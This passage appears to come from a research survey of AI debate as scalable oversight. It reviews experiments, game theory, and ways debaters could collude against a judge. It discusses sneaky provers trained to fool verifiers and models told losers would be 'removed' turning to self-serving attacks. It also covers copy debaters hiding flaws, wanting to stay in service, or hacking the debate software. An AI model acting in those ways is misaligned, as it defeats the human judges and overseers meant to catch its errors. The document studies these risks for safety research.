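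The table shows the judge's *macro-F1*, which is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when giving it with the share of cases deserving that verdict that the judge finds. Macro-F1 penalises a judge who accepts every solution. If 61% of the solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

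| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
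| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight cases: both logic pairs, the larger Qwen pair on code and mathematics, and gpt-oss on mathematics. On mathematics, gpt-oss judges did as well with the bare solution as with debate, so debate's advantage there came from consultancy misleading them. Debate improved on the bare solution in four cases, by 5 to 19 points. The size of the gain also depends on how the judge's prompt is worded. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the earlier preprint on the code and logic tasks, a simpler prompt cut the larger Qwen pair's gain over consultancy on code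 from 14 points to 7.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. On code, the gpt-oss judge failed to check. It had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Even the larger Qwen judge seems to have relied on the critic. Its recall on code was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Under the mixed-sum rule, a critic gains from false objections once they succeed more than half the time, and with a judge that relies on the critic this heavily, they may succeed about that often. The recall figures don't measure this success rate, q, directly, because they also include cases where the critic wrongly endorsed a bad solution.

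Rebuttals made almost no difference. Where debate helped on code and logic, judges reached the same verdict with or without them in 94–99% of cases. One independent critique was enough, although rebuttals might still matter in training.

A reader who had worked on zero-sum debate objected that this was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, since the critic reasons about the solution and reports its conclusion. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial and said they hoped to train models under both the mixed-sum and the zero-sum rule. The objection limits what the results can support, because the critic had no incentive to lie and the experiment therefore measured the value of an honest second opinion.

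The same reader worried that macro-F1 favours judges who give a balanced mix of verdicts, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that guessing would explain only about 1 point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair on code. Plain accuracy also rose, by about 11 points on the logic tasks and 8 on code for that pair.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

In a prover-verifier game, the speaker and the judge have the same interest when a claim is true and opposite interests when it is false. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes training language models at OpenAI in such a game, using school mathematics problems with known answers.

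A large model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. It earned a reward for convincing solutions that were correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The verifier saw one solution at a time, so the arrangement resembles consultancy more than debate.

Training repeated this contest over several rounds. The helpful prover solved more problems, and people given 45 seconds per solution became better at checking its work. New sneaky provers, trained separately, needed more and more steps to learn to fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to be correct. It solved even more problems, but its solutions became very hard to follow. They call the difference in performance a legibility tax.

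The helpful prover got worse towards the end of each round, as the sneaky role learned to make mistakes. This may be because the two roles shared one set of weights. Training also went less well when Kirchner and colleagues used a reward that put whether a solution was correct or incorrect, as its role required, ahead of how persuasive it was. They suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, which let the verifier recognise the role without checking the mathematics.

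Like the joint penalty, this method needs correct answers to decide which solutions to reward. The hope is that a verifier trained on problems with known answers will remain reliable on other problems.

### Two provers who share everything except a channel

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) places debate and prover-verifier games in one mathematical framework. In its basic protocol, one prover exchanges messages with a verifier, which then accepts or rejects a claim. The verifier tries to minimise T + F, where T is its worst-case probability of rejecting a true claim and F is its worst-case probability of accepting a false one. The prover tries to minimise T − F, so the two share the goal of having true claims accepted but have opposite goals for false ones.

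Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this reward leads to sound proofs under certain conditions. They use a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then chooses its best reply. If a valid proof system exists for a problem, the approximate Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems. With enough rounds, the protocol covers PSPACE, the same class of problems as debate. In theory, then, a weak judge can get reliable answers from a strong speaker without strictly opposed rewards.

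In a version with two provers, both get the same reward, so neither gains from the other's defeat. They may agree on a plan in advance, but they can't communicate while the verifier questions them. The verifier can therefore cross-examine them, as a detective questions two suspects in separate rooms. It might ask one prover for a complete argument and the other about a single step, without telling either what it asked the other. A judge can't check debaters this way if they read each other's statements. The two-prover protocol covers NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and that computer scientists believe is larger.

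Hammond and Adam-Day tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as verifier on deciding whether Python programs met their specifications. The protocols with one prover or two cooperating provers improved accuracy most, by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. The version with two cooperating provers also had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. But the ranking depended on the training method. When Hammond and Adam-Day sometimes replaced the verifier's guess with the true label during training, the verifier working alone improved greatly, and debate did particularly well on the programs that verifiers persistently misjudged.

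### Coupling two agents' rewards

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) approaches the problem through mechanism design, the economic study of rules that lead self-interested agents to a result the designer wants. In its model, the designer doesn't know what the AI agents want or can do, but can commit in advance to rewards that depend on the agents' reports and actions. The agents act instead of arguing before a judge, so the results apply to debate only by analogy.

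One of their examples has two agents who both know the right action, θ, but each prefers an action that differs from θ by some amount, called its bias. An agent with bias b loses the square of the distance between its action and θ + b. The human wants both actions to equal θ but knows neither θ nor the biases. The human does know a curve on which the two biases lie, and along it, the larger one agent's bias is in one direction, the larger the other's is in the opposite direction.

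Suppose the right budget for a project is 100, but Alice prefers 106 and Bob prefers 98. The human knows only that Bob's bias is always a third as large as Alice's and in the opposite direction. If the human fined both equally and heavily for disagreeing, they would settle near 102, halfway between their preferences. Bergemann and colleagues show how to set unequal fines that bring both close to the right budget. In one version, Alice pays 7 times the square of the difference between their two budgets, and Bob pays twice that square. Alice then sets 100.4 and Bob sets 99.6, and neither can gain by changing their own figure.

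In general, if the biases are b₁ and b₂, the agents choose θ − η(b₂ − b₁)/2 and θ + η(b₂ − b₁)/2. The designer sets η, which is 0.1 in the example, and a smaller η brings both actions closer to θ. The designer can also work out the biases from the remaining disagreement. Here the actions differ by 0.8, and dividing by η gives a gap of 8 between the biases. Since the ratio of the biases is known, the gap determines each of them. The equilibrium is unique, so the designer doesn't have to rely on the agents finding the right one.

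The scheme depends mostly on the biases lying on a known curve. If Alice and Bob both wanted 106, both would set 106, and they would never be fined because they would never disagree. Two copies of one model could easily share a bias like this. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on any known curve, and leave open how a designer should couple rewards in that case.

Their equilibrium also assumes that each agent decides alone. They don't analyse agents who coordinate, but the effect follows from their formula. Together, Alice and Bob pay 9 times the square of their disagreement, however the designer divides the fines between them. If they maximised their combined payoff, they would ignore the division, which was meant to correct Alice's larger bias, and would choose roughly 102.2 and 101.8. Coordination would do no harm if their biases were equal and opposite,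 because the midpoint would then be the truth.

### Scoring agents against each other's reports

Bergemann and colleagues also consider rewarding an agent for how well its report predicts another agent's report. Suppose two AI reviewers check a program that has a 50% chance of being sound. Exactly one of them finds a fault if the program is faulty, and neither does if it is sound. Both reviewers want the human to approve the program, but the human wants to approve it only if it is sound.

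A reviewer who found a fault knows that the other found none, while one who found nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other found nothing either. The human converts each reviewer's report into the corresponding prediction about the other's report, then scores that prediction against what the other reports. If the other is honest, a reviewer who found a fault scores 1 by admitting it and 7/9 by hiding it. One who found nothing scores 5/9 on average by saying so and 1/3 by inventing a fault. Honesty scores 2/9 more either way, and the designer can multiply the scores until the difference outweighs any other motive.

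With this method, Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can bring about any behaviour the agents are capable of, if agents with different private information or preferences also have different beliefs about each other. The designer must know those beliefs and be able to offer rewards and punishments of any size. These are strong assumptions, and the paper presents the result as a benchmark.

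The proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but the reviewers can still score higher by agreeing to hide faults. When both are honest, each scores 2/3 on average. If both always report that they found nothing, each scores 7/9, and the human approves every faulty program. Either reviewer could then score 1 by breaking the agreement and reporting a fault, so the agreement lasts only if each can rely on the other to keep it.

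## The case for more than two debaters or more than one judge

Two debaters who agree to hide flaws need to trust only each other. If a designer adds a third, the agreement has to include all three, and any of them can break it by reporting a flaw. More debaters may also find more flaws, and a debater who knows one judge's blind spots may not know those of a panel. However, two of three debaters can side against the third, and several judges can all make the same mistake.

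### A new pair of debaters at each step

In the ordinary game, a debater who has said something false usually does best by defending it. Suppose Alice says the judge's passport will arrive too late for a trip to Bali, then realises she misread the date. Her reward depends on one verdict at the end of the debate, and admitting the mistake would help Bob, so she spends her remaining turns defending the claim.

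Irving and colleagues sketched a version of debate without this incentive. A new Alice and a new Bob speak at each step, and the judge reads the whole debate before deciding who won within each pair. Suppose Alice₂ made the false claim about the passport. Alice₇ is rewarded for beating Bob₇ and gains nothing if Alice₂ wins, so she should say that Alice₂ was wrong if that is the most useful thing she can say.

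Alice₂ can therefore lose to Bob₂ because of something that Alice₇ revealed five steps later. Any later debater on either side might gain by exposing Alice's lie, whereas only Bob does in the ordinary game. The rewards also stay zero-sum, since each step has one winner and one loser.

Training would benefit if the judge could score each statement in a debate, because a single verdict on ten statements doesn't show which ones led to it. But scoring each statement is harder than picking a winner. An amateur can see who won a finished game of Go, but can't easily tell which moves were mistakes. Similarly, a judge might know by the end of a debate that Alaska is the better choice without knowing whether the fourth statement, about ferry timetables, helped show it.

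The two-player game is a special case of this design in which every Alice gets the same score. Irving and colleagues knew of no natural way to derive the larger game from the two-player one. They concluded that the larger game might be the stronger model if people could judge it and developers could train for it. They also noted that the most impressive self-play results had come from zero-sum games.

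The special case also suggests how the design could fail. When two statements would serve Alice₇ equally well, she can pick the one that helps Alice₂. If all the Alices do this, they behave like a single debater again and defend each other's lies.

### One honest server among several

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem, in which a client with a slow computer pays untrusted servers to run a large computation. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a method called refereed delegation, in which the client gives the same computation to several servers and acts as the referee. The client is guaranteed to find the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

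Suppose a program takes about a million steps and two servers report different results. The client can't run the program, but it can find the first step on which the servers disagree:

1. Each server sends a *hash* of the computer's final state. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and the method needs a kind for which nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same fingerprint.
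2. If the fingerprints differ, the client asks both servers for the fingerprint of the state halfway through.
3. If those match, the dispute is about the second half of the computation. If they differ, it is about the first half. The client then asks about the middle of that half, and so on.
4. After about 20 questions, one step remains. The servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.
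5. The client runs that one step itself and sees which server was wrong.

To run the step, the client needs only the few words of memory that the step uses. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, explain how the client can check that a server has reported those words correctly. The server hashes every word in memory, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, which is the fingerprint of the whole state. To prove what a word was, the server sends it with one neighbouring hash from each level, and the client recomputes the fingerprint. For a memory of a billion words, that takes about 30 extra hashes.

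One honest server is enough for the client to get the correct answer. Suppose each of three servers is honest with probability 0.7, independently of the others. At least one is honest 97.3% of the time. A client who took a vote would need an honest majority, which occurs only 78.4% of the time.

Canetti and colleagues built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and found it practical on real cloud servers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one of the later protocols is used commercially among competing provers and gives them an incentive to be truthful. This is closer to debate, because the operator relies on the provers' interests instead of assuming that one of them is honest by nature.

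The 2018 debate paper contains nearly the same procedure. Alice states the result of a long simulation and its state halfway through, Bob says which half contains an error, and they continue until they disagree about one step. Irving and colleagues also describe a case where this fails. If every step of the simulation involves chance, Alice can choose the chance events so that each step looks plausible and Bob has no single wrong step to point to, even though the final result would almost never happen.

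The guarantee therefore needs a computation with all randomness fixed, a starting state that everyone accepts, and steps small enough for the client to run. It also needs an honest server that can do all the work and answer every question. An argument about a holiday doesn't fit these conditions well. Two honest debaters may value beaches differently, and there is no sequence of intermediate states on which they must agree.

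The assumption that one server is honest is also a strong one for debate, because debate is meant to produce honest debaters. If all the servers are copies of one model that has learned a falsehood, they report the same wrong result, so the client sees no dispute and never checks a step.

Extra participants can also make more work for the honest one. In the earlier protocols, an honest server has to defeat every false claim, either all at once or one after another. This is a serious weakness on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can join, because an attacker can invent thousands of participants to exhaust the honest one. Nehab and Teixeira arrange the disputes as a tournament, so the honest participant's work during disputes grows only with the logarithm of the number of dishonest participants. Against 1,023 false claims, it faces roughly 10 rounds instead of up to 1,023 disputes.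 But every participant has to do more work before any dispute begins.

A human judge could face a similar overload. If 20 debaters each raise an objection, somebody has to answer all 20 and the judge has to read the answers. Objections in ordinary language have no fingerprints that would let the judge dismiss most of them quickly.

### Two against one

Two debaters with opposed rewards can't both gain by working together. With three debaters, two can gain at the expense of the third even when the total reward is fixed.

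Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each give an answer, and the judge names one winner, who receives a reward of 1. Each has time to criticise one rival. If Alice criticises Bob, Bob criticises Carol and Carol criticises Alice, each has an expected reward of 1/3. But suppose Alice and Bob back each other and both criticise Carol, who criticises Alice, so the judge hears nothing against Bob's answer. The judge sees two experts against one and picks Alice with probability 0.4, Bob with probability 0.4 and Carol with probability 0.2. The rewards still add up to 1, but Alice and Bob have raised their expected rewards at Carol's expense. If only Carol had the true answer, it wins a fifth of the time instead of a third.

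Alice and Bob can both end up criticising Carol without arranging it. Suppose Alice criticises Bob, Bob criticises Carol, and Carol criticises Alice. Alice can raise her expected reward from 1/3 to 0.4 by switching to Carol, so this circle is not an equilibrium. Once Alice and Bob are both criticising Carol, nobody gains by switching alone. Alice would fall back to 1/3, Bob would still get 0.4, and Carol gets 0.2 whichever rival she criticises. This can't happen with two debaters, because each has only one rival to criticise.

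These numbers depend on the judge being swayed by how many critics there are. If the judge considered only whether the criticisms were sound, Alice would have no reason to join in. But people often take agreement between experts as evidence, and it is good evidence when the experts reached their views independently.

John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed a theory of such alliances in their 1944 book on game theory. Its basic idea is to describe a game by what each possible coalition can secure when its members fully cooperate (Forgó, 2004, *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*). In the example, one debater can secure 0.2, any two can secure 0.8, and all three together can secure 1.

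A way of dividing the reward is in the *core* of a game if no coalition could do better by breaking away. The example has no such division. Each pair of debaters would need at least 0.8 between them to have no reason to break away. Those three requirements add up to 2.4, which counts each debater twice, so the debaters would need at least 1.2 in total, but there is only 1 to share. If Alice and Bob take 0.4 each, for instance, Carol can offer Bob 0.5 to join her and keep 0.3 for herself. Alice can then make a better offer to one of them.

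No alliance is secure, so collusion may be harder to sustain than the first calculation suggests. But when one alliance breaks up, another pair can gain by forming a new one. The theory also assumes that players can make binding agreements and pass rewards to each other. Debaters have no such agreements, although one could pass some of its reward to another by conceding a point.

A Nash equilibrium doesn't protect the judge from alliances between debaters. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that players act without collaborating. Even if a designer proved that honesty was the only equilibrium of a three-player debate, two debaters might gain by deviating together.

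A third debater is most useful when a single dissenter can prove its point to the judge. In refereed delegation, a client asks several servers to do the same computation and runs the disputed step itself if they disagree, so one honest server is enough to expose any number of dishonest ones. If Alice and Bob both tell the judge that the lodge in Alaska is open and Carol says it is closed, Carol needs evidence the judge can check, such as a notice from the owner, because otherwise the judge has only her word against theirs.

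### The player who makes no moves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also showed that any game can be made zero-sum by adding a player who makes no moves and whose reward is minus the sum of everyone else's rewards.

In the version of the earlier flaw-exposing game where Alice and Bob each earn 1 if both stay silent, their combined reward is 2 for mutual silence and 1 otherwise. If we count the judge as a third player, whose reward is −2 when both are silent and −1 otherwise, the three rewards always add up to zero. But Alice and Bob have the same choices and rewards as before, so mutual silence is still an equilibrium. Any two-player game that allows collusion can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game in the same way, by adding a player whose reward is the negative of the other two players' combined reward.

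Mathematicians use the extra player to prove results about equilibria. The economist Tanaka, for example, lets this player choose subsidies for the others and uses a minimax theorem to show that the original game has a Nash equilibrium. Three-player zero-sum games are hard to solve because adding the extra player turns any two-player game into one. A fast method for them would therefore solve every two-player game, which is a PPAD-hard problem.

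### Contests that split into pairs

Some games with many players keep some of the convenient properties of two-player zero-sum games. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, studies games made up of separate contests between pairs of players. Each player chooses one strategy, uses it in all of its contests, and receives the sum of the results. The game is zero-sum if the players' rewards always add up to zero.

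Linear programming can find a Nash equilibrium of such a game, as in the two-player case. If every player uses a no-regret method, their average strategies also converge to a Nash equilibrium, because the players' marginal strategies in any coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game form one.

Other useful properties of two-player zero-sum games disappear with more players, including a fixed value for each player. Cai and colleagues give an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol each show a coin. Alice always shows heads. She wins 1 from Bob if their coins match and pays him 1 if they don't. Bob wins 1 from Carol if their coins match and pays her 1 if they don't. If Carol shows heads, Bob breaks even whatever he does, because he wins 1 from one player and loses 1 to the other. If he shows tails, Alice loses 1 and Carol gains 1. If he tosses his coin, Alice and Carol both break even on average.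 Both outcomes are equilibria, so Alice and Carol don't have a fixed value in this game.

The example also shows that players in a polymatrix game can do each other favours. Bob can give Carol a point at Alice's expense without lowering his own score, which raises Bob and Carol's combined score by 1. The theorem makes equilibria easier to find and learn, but it doesn't rule out alliances that benefit their members.

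Equilibrium strategies aren't interchangeable either. Suppose each player now chooses freely between heads and tails, and Alice wants to match Bob, Bob wants to match Carol, and Carol wants to match Alice. Everyone showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone showing tails. But if Alice learned tails while the others learned heads, Carol would lose 2 and could win 2 instead by switching to tails. Debaters trained in separate runs could likewise have strategies that don't form an equilibrium together.

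Under the rules of the 2018 sketch, the design with a new pair at every step generally isn't a polymatrix game, even though each debater competes with one partner. Suppose Alice₂ lies and Bob₇ exposes her, which makes Bob₂ the winner of the second step. Bob₂'s reward depends on Alice₂ and Bob₇ jointly, because the lie helps him only if somebody exposes it, and the exposure helps him only if there was a lie. In a polymatrix game, his reward would be the sum of one part that depends on him and Alice₂ and another that depends on him and Bob₇. No such sum gives the right reward for all four combinations of Alice₂'s and Bob₇'s choices.

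A designer could force the game into this form by having the judge look at each pair's two statements in isolation. But this would remove the design's main attraction, which was that a later debater's discovery could count against an earlier lie. Another option is to transfer reward from the liar to whoever exposed the lie. Bob₇ would receive, say, 0.2 from Alice₂, and the transfer would depend only on the two of them. This works if the judge can assess the accusation from their two statements. If the verdict also depends on Alice₈'s reply, the transfer again involves a third debater.

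Debaters also choose what to say in response to earlier statements, while the basic theorem covers players who choose their strategies at the start. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) extends the result to games that move from one state to the next, if a single player controls each move. The rewards must still be sums over pairs, so the extension doesn't remove the difficulty with Bob₂.

### Four and ten models told that the loser will be removed

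In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when several language models compete in one discussion. They prompted each model, without any training, to treat the discussion as a zero-sum game with a single winner, and warned that the loser would receive no benefits and "will be removed from the platform". In each round, the models made their proposals at the same time, after reading everything from the earlier rounds.

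One group had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The other had the top ten models on a public leaderboard in August 2025, including those four. Both groups worked on factual questions that require searching, open-ended research questions, and short persuasive essays. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy on the factual questions. For the other two tasks, they extracted the claims in each answer and had a language model check them against search results to produce a factuality score.

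They also had a language model rate the answers for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about the speaker's own work, and personal attacks. The table lists the combined score as "over-competition", and a higher score means more of these behaviours.

| Setting | Factual questions: accuracy | Over-competition | Research: factuality | Over-competition | Essays: factuality | Over-competition |
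|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, ordinary discussion | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Four models, competing | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| Four models, competing, with fair judge | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Ten models, competing | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Ten models, competing, with fair judge | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

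Among four models, the competitive prompt lowered accuracy slightly and roughly halved factuality on the essays. The share of essay discussions in which answers drifted measurably away from the topic rose from 14.7% to 80.7%, but the share for the research questions fell from 25.4% to 17.5%.

The fair judge scored each proposal after every round and gave advice on improving it. With this feedback, the models boasted and attacked each other less, and factuality partly recovered. But accuracy on the factual questions fell by half or more in both groups. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the models converge and discouraged the guesses that a hard search requires. They didn't add the judge to an ordinary discussion, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain in factuality came from calmer competition rather than the advice.

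Increasing the number of models from four to ten did not change the pattern much, though over-competition scores were somewhat lower in the larger group. This is weak evidence about the effect of the number of debaters, because the six added models may have been less competitive than the original four. There was also no ordinary discussion among ten models, or competition between two, for comparison.

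The experiment mainly shows, for debate as a method of supervision, that a threatening prompt changes how models write. Ma and colleagues scored the debaters' own answers and didn't test whether a weaker judge could pick the right answer after hearing the debate. An inflated, aggressive debate might still expose the flaw that matters, although it would probably be harder to follow.

One variation produced something like two against one. Ma and colleagues replaced the outside judge with a vote among the models on whose proposal was the worst, and told them the result. The votes mostly tracked the quality of the answers, and voting also reduced over-competition. But as the group eliminated more models over successive rounds, voters increasingly criticised rivals to save themselves. When debaters judge each other, this will probably get worse as more depends on the vote.

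### Panels of judges

Judges from outside the debate have no such interest in the result. Suppose a false argument fools each of three judges 30% of the time, and they err independently. It fools all three 2.7% of the time and exactly two of them 18.9% of the time, so it wins a majority 21.6% of the time. With five judges, it wins 16.3% of the time. But if the three judges are identical, they all make the same mistakes, and the argument wins 30% of the time, as it would with one judge.

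Most panels will be somewhere in between. Suppose that in half of all debates the three judges react as one, and in the other half they err independently. The majority is then wrong 25.8% of the time, so the panel keeps only half of its advantage over a single judge. Even an unlimited number of judges would be wrong 15% of the time, because of the debates in which they all react alike.

Voting also helps only if each judge is usually right. If each judge accepts a false argument 60% of the time, a majority of three independent judges will accept it 64.8% of the time. On the hardest questions, a panel could therefore be worse than one judge.

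The designer can require a panel of judges to be unanimous before accepting an answer. Three independent judges, each fooled 30% of the time, would then accept a false answer only 2.7% of the time. But if each accepts a correct answer 90% of the time, all three would accept it only 72.9% of the time. Requiring unanimity suits decisions where accepting a false answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

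Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

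In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much more two models' mistakes overlap than their accuracy alone would predict. They found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own. A judging panel built from the best available models may therefore be less independent than the number of developers suggests, and it may favour debaters that share its errors.

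Neither study measured how often the same argument fools two judges. The 60% figure is about which wrong answer models choose when both are wrong, so it can't be used as the share of debates in which judges react alike. Two models could make similar mistakes on exam questions and still differ in how easily a confident debater sways them. To find out, a researcher would have to show the same debates to several judges and count how often they misjudge the same debate.

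Training could also make the judges' errors more alike than they were at the start. An argument that exploits a weakness in only one judge loses the vote, so a debater that learns from the verdicts will come to exploit weaknesses that two or three judges share. Judges who seemed independent on ordinary debates might then be wrong on almost all the same ones.

How quickly this happens depends on how the designer turns votes into rewards. Under majority rule, an argument that fools two judges out of three earns the full reward, and the debater gains nothing by convincing the third. If Alice's reward is instead the share of judges she convinces and Bob's is the rest, the same argument earns her only two thirds. The rewards remain zero-sum, and Bob gains by winning over one more judge even when he can't win the majority.

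Asking one model to vote several times is a weaker safeguard than using several different judges. The eight votes in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment came from a single judge model, so they could average out its random variation but not an error it makes every time. Arnesen and colleagues also trained their debaters with a single judge model. Neither experiment shows whether a panel of different judges would stay reliable for longer during training, or whether the debaters would learn the mistakes its members share.

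## The objection that debaters with the same weights may collude under opposed rewards

Irving and colleagues wanted both debaters to run on the same weights, so that neither could tell lies too clever for the other to refute. Their opposed rewards determine which behaviour training strengthens. The objection is that training may also leave both copies of the network with some further aim, which they could pursue together against the judge's interests.

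### Why designers want copies

Two copies of one network are equally skilled, but speaking first may help or hurt a debater. To even this out, Irving and colleagues suggest having both debaters speak at once, holding each debate twice with the order reversed the second time, or giving one side extra points, as is done in Go for the player who moves second.

Copies also start with the same knowledge, so if Alice learned a fact in training that refutes her own answer, Bob learned it too. Their knowledge may diverge once the debate begins. If Alice works out the case for Alaska while Bob works out the case for Bali, each will discover things the other has not.

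The 2018 paper proposes closing this gap by letting each debater read the other's *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. If Alice worked out that the lodge in Alaska was closed before telling the judge it was open, Bob would see the numbers from that calculation. Irving and colleagues expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though Bob would still have to convince a judge who can't read activations. They add that training should treat the activations from earlier turns as fixed inputs. Otherwise Alice could learn to think in whatever way made Bob argue badly.

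Shared activations also give the debaters a channel that the judge cannot follow. Debaters trying to beat each other would use it to catch each other's lies, but if they wanted to cooperate, they could use it to agree on what to leave out of the debate.

### Opposed rewards, compatible goals

If two goals were always achieved together during training, pursuing either would have earned the same reward, so a network may have learned either one. Suppose Alice has learned to want her name on the judge's verdict form, and Bob has learned to want a high score in the database of results. The database normally copies the form, so their goals conflict. But if they can persuade the judge to write Alice's name on the form and record the win for Bob in the database, both get what they want.

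Two copies of one network have probably learned the same goal, which rules out this bargain. Whether they are opponents then depends on the goal. If each copy's goal is a high score for itself, Alice's gain is Bob's loss. If the goal is for the developer to keep their network in service, they share an aim and compete only over the verdict.

Debaters with completely opposed goals can still cooperate if they disagree about the facts. If Alice and Bob each believe that a new judge would side with them 70% of the time, both will argue for replacing the current one, although at least one of them is mistaken.

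Identical weights don't prevent such disagreements. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten language models debate copies of themselves on policy questions and, after each speech, privately estimate their chance of winning. The models knew that their opponents were equally capable. Their average confidence still rose from 64.1% after the first speech to 75.2% after the last, although the average of two opponents' chances can't exceed 50%. When models were told their chance was exactly 50%, their average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

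These figures show poor calibration rather than collusion. Overconfidence might even make a truce less likely, because a debater that expects to win 75% of open contests has less reason to settle for an even chance. But overconfidence makes joint gambles, such as replacing the judge, more attractive to both sides.

Irving and colleagues describe an extreme form of cooperation in which Alice breaks into the software that runs the debate and changes it so that both debaters win forever. They reply that Bob could win by reporting her. If he cares only about the current debate, he should report her, since that brings a sure win and the break-in might fail. If he also cares about later debates, he can expect to win only half of them against an equal opponent. Joining a break-in that succeeds more than half the time would then earn him more in the long run, even if failure meant losing every later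 debate.

### How large a shared benefit must be

In the game where each debater either exposes a flaw or stays silent, a debater wins with probability 0.9 if only it exposes a flaw, 0.1 if only its opponent does, and 0.5 otherwise. Suppose each debater also gains b when both stay silent, perhaps because an answer they both favour survives. This benefit is not part of the reward, which remains zero-sum.

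If Alice takes Bob's silence as given, she compares 0.5 + b for staying silent with 0.9 for exposing his flaw. She stays silent only if b is at least 0.4, the gain from turning an even contest into a nearly certain win. But if she expects Bob, as her copy, to make the same choice she does, she expects him to expose her flaw if she exposes his. She then compares 0.5 + b with 0.5 and stays silent for any b above zero. These thresholds come from the example's invented payoffs, not from measurements of real debaters.

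A debater that reasons this way has no reason to expose flaws even when b is zero, because it expects 0.5 whether or not it does. Opposed rewards encourage criticism only to the extent that each debater thinks its opponent might choose differently.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. According to *causal decision theory*, Alice should consider only what her choice causes, and since it doesn't cause Bob's choice, she should expose his flaw. According to *evidential decision theory*, she should also treat her choice as evidence of what Bob, her copy, will do.

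Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium that covers the cases in between. Each player assumes that if it changes its strategy, the other will make the same change with probability p and otherwise keep its current strategy. When p is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and when p is 1, the players reason as if they were exact copies.

In the exposing game, a debater that breaks a mutual silence gets 0.5 with probability p and 0.9 otherwise. The silence holds if b is at least 0.4(1 − p), which is 0.2 when p is 0.5 and only 0.04 when p is 0.9. When p is 0.9, mutual exposure also stops being an equilibrium once b exceeds about 0.044, because each debater then expects to gain by falling silent.

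The main reply to this argument is that training doesn't depend on what a debater expects of its copy. Reinforcement learning compares the rewards that followed different actions. Suppose the network stays silent 95% of the time, with each copy choosing independently. Silence then earns 0.48 on average and exposing a flaw earns 0.88, so training makes exposing flaws more common. The difference stays at 0.4 however often the network exposes flaws, and b doesn't reduce it because training doesn't use b. To collude throughout training, the debaters must either keep this difference from appearing in the rewards that training compares or pursue their shared aim in ways that don't lower their reward.

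### Opponents who know how similar they are

Even players who take each other's strategy as given can sustain cooperation if they can observe how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study players who each choose a threshold and cooperate if their measured difference from the opponent is at or below that threshold. In one version, the measurement is the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

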